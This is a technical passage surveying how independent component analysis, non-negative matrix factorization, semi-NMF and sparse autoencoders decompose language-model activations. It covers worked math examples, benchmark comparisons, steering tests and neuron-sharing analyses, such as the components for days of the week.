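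The test sentences often gave clear results. GPT-2's "after" component scored −22.4 on that word in a sentence about playing outside after homework, and −1.0 with "when" in its place. A component for video-game language scored 21.5 and 16.4 on two pieces of advice to players, and 0.2 and −0.3 on sentences with the same structure about a dinner and an office project.

The published labels also support treating low kurtosis as a warning sign. Ten of the 150 components had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less. The annotators found no clear label for six of these, had low confidence in their labels for three, and had high confidence in only one. High kurtosis was a less reliable sign of quality. One component with a value of 184 seemed to respond to a memorized string in code, and another with a value of 75 responded to apostrophes, but the annotators could not identify a pattern.

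A second expert then checked the 127 high-confidence labels by writing new test sentences. The expert supported 121 labels, partially supported the other six and rejected none. Of the 127, 112 scored at least 8 out of 10. But the expert saw each original label and the evidence for it before testing, so the agreement shows that the labels are defensible, not that two people working separately would arrive at the same ones.

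The audit did not include SAE latents, principal components or random directions, so it is hard to say whether 127 out of 150 is high. Annotators who can keep revising a label might also find labels that fit many directions ICA did not choose. ICA did better than PCA in Musil and Mareček's word-intruder test on static embeddings, but that result does not carry over to the residual stream.

### One word in four contexts

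Liu and Han illustrate the method with a paragraph that uses the word "bank" four times, twice for a financial institution and twice for the edge of a river. In GPT-2's embedding layer, all four occurrences have the same strongest components, including one for banks and mortgages and one for the letter B.

The components then diverge with context. For the first use, "Maya stopped at the bank", the strongest component at layer 6 is financial, although the words about checks and cash come later in the text. The second use follows "sitting on the grassy". Its strongest component at layer 8 is for water, though a financial component is still among the top five. By layer 10, it has components for sitting and body movement, and no financial component remains in the top five.

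The last use of "bank" also refers to a river, but its components at layer 10 include one for investment. This is not necessarily an error in ICA, because GPT-2 computes each activation from the preceding text alone. That text has just mentioned a bank with counters and vaults, and the words that identify the last one as a riverbank come after it.

Some components follow a topic over several words. One financial component at layer 6 stayed near zero in a sentence about a library. In the sentence about Maya, it became active at "bank" and remained active around "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". SAE latents on the same sentence mostly peaked at one token or a short span.

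Showing only five components per token can make ICA look sparser than it is. ICA has no sparsity constraint, so nearly every component has a nonzero score on every token, and the hundreds of smaller scores also contribute to the activation.

ICA also found familiar structure in the embedding matrices, which don't depend on context. In Qwen, "king" and "queen" share a component for royalty. "Queen" also has strong components for women and for the letter Q, while "king" has one for the letter K. The difference between the embeddings of such a pair therefore reflects spelling as well as gender.

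### Sparse probing with signed scores

Liu and Han compared ICA with SAEs using the sparse-probing test from SAEBench on two layers of each model. The test's categories are properties of whole texts, such as a news article's topic, so the test averages each feature's value over all the tokens in a text before selecting the k best features. The results are averages over eight datasets.

To put ICA's signed scores into the same non-negative form as SAE codes, the researchers split each score s into two features:

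f⁺ = max(s, 0) and f⁻ = max(−s, 0)

A score of −3 becomes 0 and 3. The split matters because the two sides of a component can represent different things, and because the test averages scores over tokens. Suppose a component scores 5 on one token, −5 on another and 0 on the other eight tokens of a text. Its average is 0, the same as in a text where it is never active. After the split, the two averages are 0.5 each, so a classifier can tell the two texts apart.

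The split doubles the number of features and adds a ReLU, so the version of ICA in this test is no longer purely linear. PCA received the same treatment, so the split alone cannot explain why ICA did better than PCA.

ICA also outperformed ITDA, which builds its dictionary from selected activations and needs little training. ICA was competitive with the public SAEs, though the study reports these results as curves without stating margins.

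The test may favor small dictionaries, which could explain ICA's results. To check this, the researchers used Matryoshka SAEs, which learn to reconstruct activations with nested groups of latents, so the first few thousand latents can serve as a smaller dictionary. At layer 12 of Gemma, the only layer they tested this way, these smaller dictionaries did worse than ICA, so small size alone is not enough to match ICA's results.

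Averaging features over each text may still help ICA in this test, because a component that stays active across a passage about money affects the average more than a latent that is active on one word. A test that required locating a concept at a particular token could favor SAEs.

In contrast to these results, Cunningham and colleagues found in 2023 that ICA performed worse than SAEs. They used a standard FastICA implementation without the repairs, but they also measured a different outcome, the quality of automated explanations. The better fits in ICA Lens may therefore explain only part of the difference.

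### Targeted probe perturbation

Sparse probing shows that a feature contains information about a category, but not that removing the feature removes that information. SAEBench tests the effect of removal with targeted probe perturbation (TPP). It first trains a classifier, or probe, for each category. It then sets the N features most associated with one category to zero, rebuilds the activation and applies all the probes again.

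The score is the drop in the target probe's accuracy minus the average drop in the others. If the world news probe's accuracy falls from 95% to 75% while the others lose 2 points on average, the score is 0.18. Features that lower every probe's accuracy by the same amount score zero.

ICA did best against public SAEs when N was small or moderate. In all three models, removing a few features greatly reduced the target probe's accuracy and affected the other probes comparatively little. SAEs became more competitive as N grew and could overtake ICA.

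Dictionary size explains much of this. At full width, GPT-2 has 768 ICA components, or 1,536 features after the split. Removing 500 features takes out about a third of the dictionary, including many features that also carry information about other categories. The ICA Lens project's main page, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, gives this as the reason ICA's unintended effects rise at N = 500. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, 500 is only 3%. SAEs also often split a concept among many latents, so removing the first few may have little effect, while removing more continues to take out information about the target.

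The test compared ICA only with public SAEs and had no results for PCA, ITDA or Matryoshka SAEs. In SAEBench itself, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on TPP at commonly used sparsity levels. The results therefore show that ICA can beat some SAEs at small N, but not that it beats the best available ones. Liu and Han also cite Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks to warn that TPP scores can depend heavily on the settings.

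TPP measures changes in the scores of classifiers trained on activations, so a lower probe score doesn't mean that the model will write about something else. The study did not test whether ICA components can steer generated text, which ICA Lens lists under *Future projects*. ICA Lens also leaves open whether the pseudoinverse is accurate and numerically stable enough for edits outside the benchmark, which matters most for layers with fewer components than dimensions.

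The largest models in the study have about two billion parameters. Hugging Face now hosts an ICA fit for Qwen 3.5 9B, and the project offers a tutorial for one layer of a 27-billion-parameter model. The fitting procedure therefore runs on larger models, but neither example tests the quality of the components. Memory also limits fitting at that size, because the current software has to load all the activations at once.

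### Overlap with SAE directions

ICA and SAEs could score similarly because they find the same directions. To check, Liu and Han found the highest absolute cosine similarity between each ICA component's writing direction and any SAE decoder direction in the same layer. They report the lowest, median and highest of these similarities among each model's audited components.

| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
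|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The larger the dictionary, the higher the best match expected by chance. In 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others would have a cosine similarity of about 0.15. With 16,384 directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, it would be about 0.09. The lowest matches are no better than chance, but the median matches are far above it.

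Even so, a cosine of 0.43 means an angle of about 65 degrees, and the SAE direction accounts for only 18% of the component's squared length. Some of these components may be mixtures of several SAE latents, as one would expect in a layer with superposition, and others may be directions that the SAE missed. Comparing single pairs of directions cannot distinguish these cases, but trying to rebuild each component from a few SAE latents might.

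The examples suggest that an ICA component and its nearest SAE latent are more likely to activate on the same text when their directions are closer. On the text that activated each ICA component most strongly, the nearest SAE latent was inactive in all three low-similarity cases and active in the other six.

When an ICA component matches an SAE latent, one can help check the other's label. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, labeled one Gemma latent as positive affirmations and encouragement, but the closest ICA component (cosine 0.73) seemed to respond to stories about women. Liu and Han tested the latent on a sentence about a woman who loves books and travel, and its activation reached 99.5. Changing the subject to a man lowered it to 77, and a sentence about a man who loves cars and football gave 41. The latent does seem to respond to gender, though the last sentence also changed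 the hobbies. Neuronpedia added ICA Lens to its releases for GPT-2 Small in November 2026, so users can look up both ICA components and SAE latents for that model there.

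## Choosing non-negativity: parts-based codes in NMF, semi-NMF and ReLU autoencoders

An ICA component can represent one thing when its score is positive and another when its score is negative. In NMF, semi-NMF and SAEs with a ReLU encoder, codes are never negative, so each direction is either absent from an activation or present in some amount.

### Why addition alone tends to give parts

Suppose a layer has four neurons and two features. Feature a = (1, 1, 0, 0) uses the first two neurons, and feature b = (0, 0, 1, 1) uses the other two. The data are the three activations a, b and a + b.

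PCA without mean subtraction finds the eigenvectors of XXᵀ, where the columns of X are the three activations. Since a and b are perpendicular and each has a squared length of 2,

XXᵀ(a + b) = 6(a + b)

XXᵀ(a − b) = 2(a − b)

The components are therefore a + b, with eigenvalue 6, and a − b, with eigenvalue 2, and neither is a feature. PCA rebuilds a as half the first component plus half the second, and b as half the first minus half the second. Subtracting the mean gives the same two directions in the opposite order.

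NMF with two components has to return a and b, up to scale. A mixed component such as a + 0.1b can't be used to reconstruct a, because it also adds activation to the last two neurons, and no other component can cancel it.

### Lee and Seung's updates and the face experiment

Lee and Seung (2001), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, fit NMF by starting from random positive matrices and alternating two updates:

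C ← C × (DᵀX) / (DᵀDC)

D ← D × (XCᵀ) / (DCCᵀ)

The products inside the parentheses are ordinary matrix products, but the multiplication and division outside them work entry by entry. Each entry is multiplied by a ratio of non-negative numbers, so it can't become negative. In the first update, the numerator contains the inner products of each direction with the data, and the denominator contains its inner products with the current reconstruction. A code grows if the reconstruction contains too little of its direction and shrinks if it contains too much.

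For example, suppose D contains a and b, and the current code for a + b is (0.5, 2). The numerators are 2 and 2 and the denominators are 1 and 4, so the new code is (1, 1), which reconstructs a + b exactly. One step is enough here only because a and b don't overlap.

Lee and Seung proved that neither update increases the squared error. They also give a second pair of updates for an error measure related to the Kullback-Leibler divergence. But the problem is not convex in D and C together, so the updates may settle in a local optimum, and different starting points can lead to different components. PCA avoids this problem because its best solution can be computed directly.

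NMF became widely known through an experiment that Lee and Seung published in 1999. They fitted 49 components to 2,429 images of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels. The PCA components included distorted whole faces, with positive and negative regions that canceled when the components were combined. Vector quantization, which represents each image by a single prototype, also gave whole faces. The NMF components were mouths, noses and other parts.

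They also applied NMF to word counts from encyclopedia articles. The word "lead" had a high weight in one component with "metal" and "copper" and in another with "person" and "rules", so NMF had separated two of the word's meanings.

### When NMF finds the right parts

Non-negativity doesn't always produce parts. Hoyer (2004) reproduced the face result in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, but NMF returned whole faces on a second collection in which the faces were less well aligned.

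In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, Donoho and Stodden study NMF geometrically. The non-negative combinations of k directions fill a cone with its tip at the origin. Fitting NMF means finding such a cone that contains all the data and lies where no coordinate is negative. If only one such cone exists, the factorization is unique, apart from the order and scale of the components.

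In the four-neuron example, the data include a and b themselves, which lie on the boundary of the allowed region, so the cone cannot be wider or narrower. If the two features always appear together, as in the activations 2a + b and a + 2b, the components could be a and b, the two activations, or many pairs in between. If b appears only with a, the data a and a + b determine the first component, but the second could be anything from b to a + b.

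Donoho and Stodden prove that NMF recovers the true parts under three conditions:

1. Every image is a non-negative sum of parts, each in one of several positions.
2. Every part in every position has a pixel of its own, which is zero for all the others. This is called separability.
3. The data contain every combination of positions.

They tested Lee and Seung's algorithm on 256 drawings of a figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. It found all 16 combinations of limb and position, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several of them. The torso is in every drawing, which violates the conditions for a unique factorization. Each drawing shows the left arm in exactly one position, so adding the torso to all four left-arm components would reconstruct every drawing exactly.

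For MLP activations, separability would require each feature to have a neuron that no other feature uses. Polysemantic neurons make this doubtful. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so NMF could still succeed without them, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Making the parts or the codes sparse

NMF often produces many zeros, but only as a side effect. Hoyer added direct control, using this measure for a vector v with n entries:

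sparseness(v) = (√n − ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂) / (√n − 1)

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖v‖₂ is the length. The measure is 1 if exactly one entry is nonzero and 0 if all entries have the same size. It is 0.59 for a and 0 for a + b.

The effect of requiring sparseness in NMF depends on which matrix is sparse. On the second collection of faces, where plain NMF had not found parts, Hoyer obtained them by requiring sparse components, and the result was not very sensitive to the exact level of sparseness. On the first collection, where plain NMF had found parts, requiring codes with a sparseness of 0.8 produced whole faces, because each component then had to account for more of any image that used it. On small patches of natural images, however, requiring sparse codes changed the components from round blobs to edges and lines, which are generally considered better features for such images.

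An SAE makes the codes sparse but lets its directions use every coordinate, so its latents are not necessarily parts in the sense of small groups of neurons. Shafran and colleagues get such groups by making the directions sparse when they fit semi-NMF to MLP activations.

### Semi-NMF and its lost uniqueness

Ding, Li and Jordan (2008) introduced semi-NMF in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* for data that contain negative values. They derive it from k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to the nearest of k cluster centers. When k-means is written as X ≈ DC, the columns of D are the centers, and each column of C is the code for one data point, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Semi-NMF lets the codes take any non-negative values, so an activation can belong to several clusters to different degrees. The algorithm usually starts from a k-means solution and then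 alternates between improving D and C.

On a small matrix with seven data points, semi-NMF with two components had an error of 0.27944. The singular value decomposition (SVD), the calculation behind PCA, had an error of 0.27940, the lowest possible with two components. The errors are expected to be close because the SVD codes of all seven points lie on one side of a line through the origin, so non-negative combinations of two directions can produce all seven codes.

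Non-negative codes can represent data on all sides of the origin in k dimensions using k + 1 directions, only one more than signed codes need, as in the earlier triangle example. The sign constraint therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, but it also does little to determine the directions.

Allowing negative entries in D has a further cost. In the four-neuron example, semi-NMF could replace a and b with a − εb and b − εa for any ε between 0 and 1, since

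a = [(a − εb) + ε(b − εa)] / (1 − ε²)

and the same holds for b with the letters exchanged. With ε = 0.5, the directions are (1, 1, −0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5, 1, 1). The codes for a are 1.33 and 0.67, both positive, and the reconstruction is exact. NMF would reject these directions because of their negative entries. Donoho and Stodden make the general point that non-negative codes alone can never give a unique answer, because any cone that contains the data fits inside a wider one.

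A sparsity penalty on the codes removes this freedom if the directions have a fixed length. With directions of length one, the codes for a add up to 1.41 if the dictionary contains a and b, and to 3.16 if it contains the two directions with ε = 0.5. The penalty favors the narrowest cone around the data.

But the narrowest cone can be the wrong one. If the true features are a and b, and the activations are 2a + b and a + 2b, the narrowest cone's edges are those two mixtures, so the penalty selects them over a and b. Sparsity makes the answer unique, but it is correct only if the features sometimes appear alone, or nearly so.

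### From semi-NMF to a ReLU autoencoder

Hoyer had already combined non-negativity with a sparsity penalty in *Non-negative Sparse Coding* (2002), arguing that both matter for learning parts. If D may also have negative entries, the problem is to minimize

‖X − DC‖² + λ‖C‖₁, with C ≥ 0

An SAE with an L1 penalty has the same objective, but a trained encoder has to produce the codes. A short calculation shows how close the two are. If the directions have length one and are at right angles, the best code for each direction can be found separately. For direction dᵢ it minimizes (cᵢ − dᵢᵀx)² + λcᵢ, and the solution for the whole code is

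c = ReLU(Dᵀx − λ/2)

This is a ReLU encoder with tied weights and an offset of −λ/2 for every latent. The ReLU enforces non-negativity, and the offset comes from the sparsity penalty. The formula is no longer exact if the directions overlap, as they must in an overcomplete dictionary. It is then, up to a scale factor, the first step of a standard iterative method for finding the codes, and an SAE's encoder has to learn to compensate for the missing steps.

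Because of this kinship, SAEs also face the tension between parts and wholes. Suppose an SAE for the four-neuron example has room for a third latent. With only the directions of a and b, both scaled to length one, the codes for a + b sum to 2.83. Adding a latent for a + b, scaled the same way, reduces the sum to 2. The penalty therefore favors storing a frequent combination as its own latent, much as requiring sparse codes in Hoyer's face experiments produced whole faces instead of parts.

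### Opposites need two directions

Suppose a layer represents "hot" as +v and "cold" as −v. PCA and ICA can describe both with one component, whose code is +1 or −1. Semi-NMF and SAEs need two directions, v and −v, because their codes cannot be negative. These methods don't mark the two directions as a pair, though a researcher could look for pairs with a cosine similarity near −1.

The better description depends on what the model represents. For a graded scale such as temperature, one signed axis is more compact and keeps the relation between the two ends. But in Musil and Mareček's word embeddings, most ICA components had only one meaningful end, and the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored unrelated features as opposite directions. Two non-negative codes suit these cases better.

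The number of directions that non-negative codes need also depends on the origin. If "hot" is at 3v and "cold" is at v, one direction with codes 3 and 1 is enough. Subtracting the mean moves them to v and −v, and non-negative codes then need two directions. PCA needs only one component whether or not the mean is subtracted, because its codes can be negative.

Even when the code is non-negative, some directions suppress a concept in the model's output rather than promote it, so Shafran and colleagues steer with both a direction and its negative.

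### Which activations allow which method

NMF needs non-negative data, which rules it out for most places in current models.

| Activations | Possible values | NMF | Semi-NMF and SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP with ReLU | Zero or positive | Yes | Yes |
| MLP with GELU | Down to about −0.17 | Only after changing the data | Yes |
| Gated MLP | Either sign | No | Yes |
| Residual stream | Either sign | No | Yes |

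GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU whose negative outputs are small, so setting them to zero would change little. A gated MLP multiplies each neuron's value by a second number that can be positive or negative, so the result can be a large negative value.

Adding a large constant to every coordinate would make any data non-negative, but it would also make the data strictly positive. Donoho and Stodden found that many different cones fit strictly positive data.

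Hoyer's image patches also contained negative values, so Hoyer split each value into a positive and a negative channel, and −2 became 0 and 2. Splitting activations this way breaks the assumption that features add up. If one feature contributes 3 to a coordinate and another contributes −2, the sum is 1 and the channels contain 1 and 0, whereas splitting the contributions before adding them would give 3 and 2.

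NMF also depends on the coordinate axes, which makes sense for neurons but not for the residual stream, where the axes have no special role. Rotating the residual stream would rotate semi-NMF's directions and leave its codes unchanged.

### Non-negative sparse codes on BERT

Researchers used non-negative sparse codes on transformers before SAEs became popular. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) fitted a single overcomplete dictionary to the activations of all 12 layers of BERT. They computed the codes with an iterative solver that ran for up to 1,000 steps per batch, and gave common words less weight so that they would not dominate the dictionary. Training took about two days on one consumer graphics card.

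Because all layers shared one dictionary, the researchers could follow a direction through the model. One direction responded to the word "left". At the input, the examples that activated it most strongly mixed several senses of the word, but by layer 4 "left" was a verb in all of them, as in "he left the city". A classifier that used only this direction's code at layer 4 distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3%, and an older tagger scored 94.1%. The comparison somewhat favors the single direction, because the researchers picked it for this word, while the taggers have to handle every word.

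Other directions responded to patterns that appeared only in later layers. Yun and colleagues checked what share of the 200 strongest examples at each layer fitted the pattern they had identified:

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African names | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lists of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Unit conversions in parentheses | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
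| Institutions with abbreviations | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |

They also edited a sentence to test a direction for strings of adjectives. The direction's code was 9.5 on the original text, a review that called some songs "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun". Replacing these words with other positive adjectives gave 9.2, negative ones 8.2 and neutral ones 6.2, while an unrelated sentence gave 0. The direction therefore seems to track praise or strong opinion as well as the grammatical pattern. The examples were selected, and the study does not compare the method with PCA or ICA, so it shows that such codes can be meaningful but not that non-negativity is the reason.

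### Semi-NMF against PCA and k-means

*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* compares PCA, k-means and semi-NMF on a model that writes captions for images. For each of several words, such as "dog", the researchers collected residual-stream activations from the last layer at the point where the model was about to write that word. They had 3,693 images for "dog". They then fitted 20 directions with each method, adding an L1 penalty to the semi-NMF codes.

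They passed each direction through the model's output matrix to find its highest-scoring words. For new images, they took the direction with the largest code and measured how well its words matched the image, using CLIPScore, a similarity score from a model trained on images and text. They also measured how many words the directions shared, since a useful dictionary should have little redundancy. The table gives averages over "dog", "bus", "train" and "cat". The baseline in the third row uses the longest activation vectors as directions.

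| Method | Match with image | Shared words |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.5% |
| k-means | 0.63 | 46% |
| Longest activations | 0.61 | 52% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.63 | 13% |

For fit to the images, random words scored 0.52 and human captions 0.76. PCA's directions were distinct, but their words fitted the images barely better than random ones. K-means fitted well but repeated the same words across clusters, probably because every cluster center contains whatever all images of dogs have in common. Semi-NMF matched k-means on fit with far less repetition. Lower repetition was its only advantage, since k-means had the better fit for five of the eight words whose results were reported separately.

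The test also puts PCA at an unnecessary disadvantage. The researchers chose the direction with the largest absolute code but always read the words from its positive end, so an image with a strongly negative code was paired with words from the wrong end. Splitting each PCA component into two non-negative features, as Liu and Han did for sparse probing, would have made the comparison fairer.

The semi-NMF directions for "dog" included ones for black dogs, long-haired dogs and hot dogs. To test how specific the directions were, the researchers labeled about 160 test images by hand and checked four directions, counting an image as active if its code was more than half the maximum. All of the active images for the hot-dog direction showed hot dogs, compared with 93% for black dogs, 76% for brown dogs and 50% for bulldogs. The bulldog direction also responded to toy dogs. The researchers suspect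 that rarer concepts are more likely to share a direction.

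## Fitting semi-NMF to MLP activations and testing what its features cause

A semi-NMF component can match a set of words or images without affecting the model, so Shafran and colleagues tested whether components change what a language model writes. They fitted semi-NMF to the MLP activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, one layer at a time. Each component is a small group of neurons that tend to be active together.

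### The factorization and its two updates

Let A be a matrix of MLP activations, with one row per neuron and one column per token. Semi-NMF approximates it as

A ≈ ZY

Z is the dictionary and Y holds the non-negative codes. Each column of Z is a component, with a positive or negative weight for every neuron, and the matching row of Y lists how much of that component is present at each token.

The fit starts with random numbers between 0 and 1 in Y and random Gaussian numbers in Z. It then alternates between two updates. With Y fixed, finding Z is an ordinary least-squares problem with a direct solution:

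Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The small constant λ keeps the inverse stable. With Z fixed, the codes change by multiplication:

Y ← Y × √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

Here [·]₊ keeps the positive entries of a matrix, [·]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones, and both set everything else to zero. The outer multiplication, the division and the square root are elementwise. Lee and Seung's update for NMF relies on inner products that are never negative. In semi-NMF they can be negative, so this update moves the negative terms to the other side of the fraction to keep the codes non-negative.

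For example, suppose there are two neurons, the components are (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and the activation is (1, 1), so the correct code is (1, 1). Each component has an inner product of 1 with the activation, 5 with itself and −4 with the other component. If the code starts at (0.5, 2), the two ratios are (1 + 4·2)/(5·0.5) = 3.6 and (1 + 4·0.5)/(5·2) = 0.3. Their square roots are 1.90 and 0.55, so the new code is (0.95, 1.10). One more step gives (1.01, 1.02).

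Shafran and colleagues also tried initializing semi-NMF with k-means and with an SVD. The average scores in their tests barely changed, but the fits converged faster, after about 1,500 iterations with k-means and 2,500 with an SVD, instead of 3,300. Runs with similar scores may still have found different components.

### Keeping 1% of the neurons

At every training step, the procedure keeps the largest 1% of each component's weights by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. Llama's MLP layers have 14,336 neurons each, so a component uses about 143 of them. For GPT-2 Small, which has narrower layers, the procedure keeps 5%.

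This rule can remove some of semi-NMF's ambiguity. In the earlier four-neuron example, semi-NMF could replace the true part (1, 1, 0, 0) with (1, 1, −0.5, −0.5) and still reconstruct the data exactly. Keeping only the two largest weights recovers (1, 1, 0, 0). But this helps only if the model's features correspond to small groups of neurons. The rule also doesn't make the codes sparse, so a token may use many components at once.

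Llama did best with 1% in the steering test described below, although the differences were small in some layers. In the concept detection test, 5% or 10% did slightly better in some layers.

A component z with 143 nonzero weights writes a weighted sum of 143 columns of the MLP's output matrix W into the residual stream. Multiplying this direction, Wz, by the model's final output matrix shows which tokens the component promotes or suppresses.

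Shafran and colleagues used a very small training set. They drew 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia and had GPT-4o mini write ten sentences about each. At around 20 tokens per sentence, these 200 sentences would give about 4,000 activations, fewer than the number of neurons in one Llama layer. They fitted between 100 and 400 components to these activations. One component in Llama's first layer responded to "resonate" and its variants, and one in layer 23 responded to passages about historical records, such as stone carvings and old archives.

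### Concept detection

The first test checks whether a component responds to new sentences about its supposed concept. GPT-4o mini described each component from the tokens with the largest codes in Y. The researchers then generated five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, they took the highest cosine similarity between the component and any token's activation. The score is

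log(average for concept sentences / average for neutral sentences)

If the averages are 0.3 and 0.1, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. A score of zero means the component does not distinguish between the two sets.

Across the layers and models, more than 75% of components generally had positive scores. In Llama, the average score was 2.99 at layer 0, fell to 0.81 at layer 12, rose to 2.35 at layer 18 and was 0.48 in the last layer. If the scores are natural logarithms, then in the first layer a typical component was about 20 times as similar to concept sentences as to neutral ones, and in the last layer about 1.6 times. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the first layer is easier to decompose because attention has not yet mixed much context into the activations. Fitting more components usually raised the scores, but at layer 12 of Gemma it lowered them.

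Semi-NMF scored about as well as, or better than, public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and it beat SAEs trained on the same 200 sentences. But the test is fairly easy because the neutral sentences had to be about a completely unrelated topic, so a component that responds to any programming language could pass as a JavaScript detector. The test also uses cosine similarity instead of each method's own codes, so SAE latents lose the threshold that normally keeps them at zero on irrelevant text.

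### Steering from "I think that"

For the steering test, the researchers gave the model the prompt "I think that" and amplified one component while the model continued the text. Because the same multiplier can be too weak for one component and destructive for another, they adjusted the strength to reach a target KL divergence, which measures how far the steered next-token probabilities are from the original ones. They used seven targets and tried each component and its negative, which gave 14 settings. They generated eight completions per setting, or 112 per component.

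GPT-4o mini rated each completion from 0 to 2 on both fluency and how well it expressed the concept, using prompts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. The main score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, so a completion rated 0 on either one scores 0. Each component's result is its best score across the 14 settings.

Semi-NMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE at every layer tested in Llama and Gemma. It also often matched or beat difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on 72 neutral sentences from the average on 72 concept sentences. The table shows semi-NMF's average scores for Llama with different shares of neurons kept.

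| Neurons kept | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The best average score was only 0.45 out of a possible 2, which means many components steered weakly. Scores were lowest in the first layer because changes there pass through the whole network. Changes there often brought out the concept but made the text less fluent.

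Shafran and colleagues attribute semi-NMF's advantage over difference-in-means to noise, since an average over concept sentences also picks up other things those sentences share. The choice of concepts may also have helped semi-NMF. In later layers, GPT-4o mini described each component using the tokens that the component most promotes or suppresses, so the target concept was something the component was already likely to affect. Difference-in-means had to target the same concept using only sentences about it.

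### How strong is the case against SAEs?

The two SAE baselines differ from semi-NMF in ways that make the comparison hard to interpret.

| | Semi-NMF | Size-matched SAEs | Public SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to | MLP activations | MLP activations | MLP outputs |
| Training data | 200 concept sentences | The same 200 sentences | Large text collections |
| Directions in the dictionary | 100 | 100 | Many thousands |
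| Directions steered | All 100 | All 100 | 100 at random |

The researchers trained 252 size-matched SAEs, with 18 combinations of settings for each of 14 layers, and compared 2,520 checkpoints. Still, 100 latents and 200 sentences are far from the conditions SAEs are designed for. With weak sparsity settings, latents were active too often, and with strong ones, many never activated. For Gemma, the researchers dropped sparsity as a selection criterion and chose checkpoints only by their effect on the model's predictions. They expect small SAEs could do better with more tuning.

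The public SAEs were trained on plenty of data, but a random latent may respond to a rare word or a punctuation pattern, which is hard to express after "I think that". The semi-NMF components came from sentences written to illustrate clear concepts. Someone who wants to steer a model would search an SAE for a suitable latent, so the average performance of random latents is weak evidence of how well the best one would work.

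The steering test also left out PCA and ICA, so semi-NMF's results could come from its non-negative codes, the small groups of neurons, the clean training sentences or the choice of MLP activations. Running PCA and ICA on the same 200 sentences, and keeping the largest 1% of weights in each component, would help separate these explanations. The study fitted at most 500 components, so it doesn't show whether semi-NMF would work at the scale of a public SAE.

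The best-supported conclusion is that semi-NMF can find directions with a causal effect from very little data, while an SAE of the same size is hard to train on so little.

### Shared neurons for the days of the week

Each component is a list of neurons, so we can check which neurons two components share. Shafran and colleagues did this for the components that correspond to the seven days of the week. All seven shared a core set of neurons, and Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the weekdays.

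They then amplified groups of neurons in GPT-2 Large, again after the prompt "I think that". One group contained the neurons that all seven components share, and each of the others contained the neurons exclusive to one day. They measured the change in each day's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The table compares each exclusive group's effect on its own day with its effect on the other six.

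| Amplified neurons | Own day | Other days, average | Other days, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −2.7 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −3.1 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −0.6 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.4 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.3 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −1.2 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

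Monday's exclusive neurons raise the "Monday" logit by 2.0 and lower the "Tuesday" logit by 0.8, which multiplies the odds of "Monday" relative to "Tuesday" by e^2.8, or about 16. Each day's exclusive neurons raise that day's logit most and lower the logits of the other days, except that Thursday's also raise "Wednesday" slightly and Saturday's also raise "Sunday".

The shared neurons raise the logits of all seven days by similar amounts, between 4.7 and 6.0, as one would expect if they represent days in general. But the published logits cover only the names of days, so the same neurons could also raise those of months, dates or other common words.

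### Merging components into broader ones

Shafran and colleagues looked for such hierarchies more systematically by applying semi-NMF to its own components. They factored Z into a smaller set of directions and repeatedly factored the result, going for instance from 400 components to 200, 100 and 50. They then used gradient descent to adjust all levels together so that their product reconstructed the original activations. In GPT-2 Small, components for single days merged into groups such as the weekend, and then into one component for days in general, which is the reverse of the feature splitting seen in larger SAEs.

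To test whether this happens more widely, they used 873 sentences about objects and their parts or members, such as a car and its tires. They fitted 500 components and merged them into 200. They then linked each merged component (the parent) to the original components that contributed at least 2.5% of its weight (the children). Among parents with two or more children, they measured coverage as follows.

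1. Amplify each child separately on 20 prompts, and note the ten tokens whose logits rise most.
2. Amplify the parent, and note the 50 tokens whose logits rise most.
3. Calculate the share of the children's tokens that are also on the parent's list.

| Model | Parents tested | Coverage, true children | Coverage, random components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

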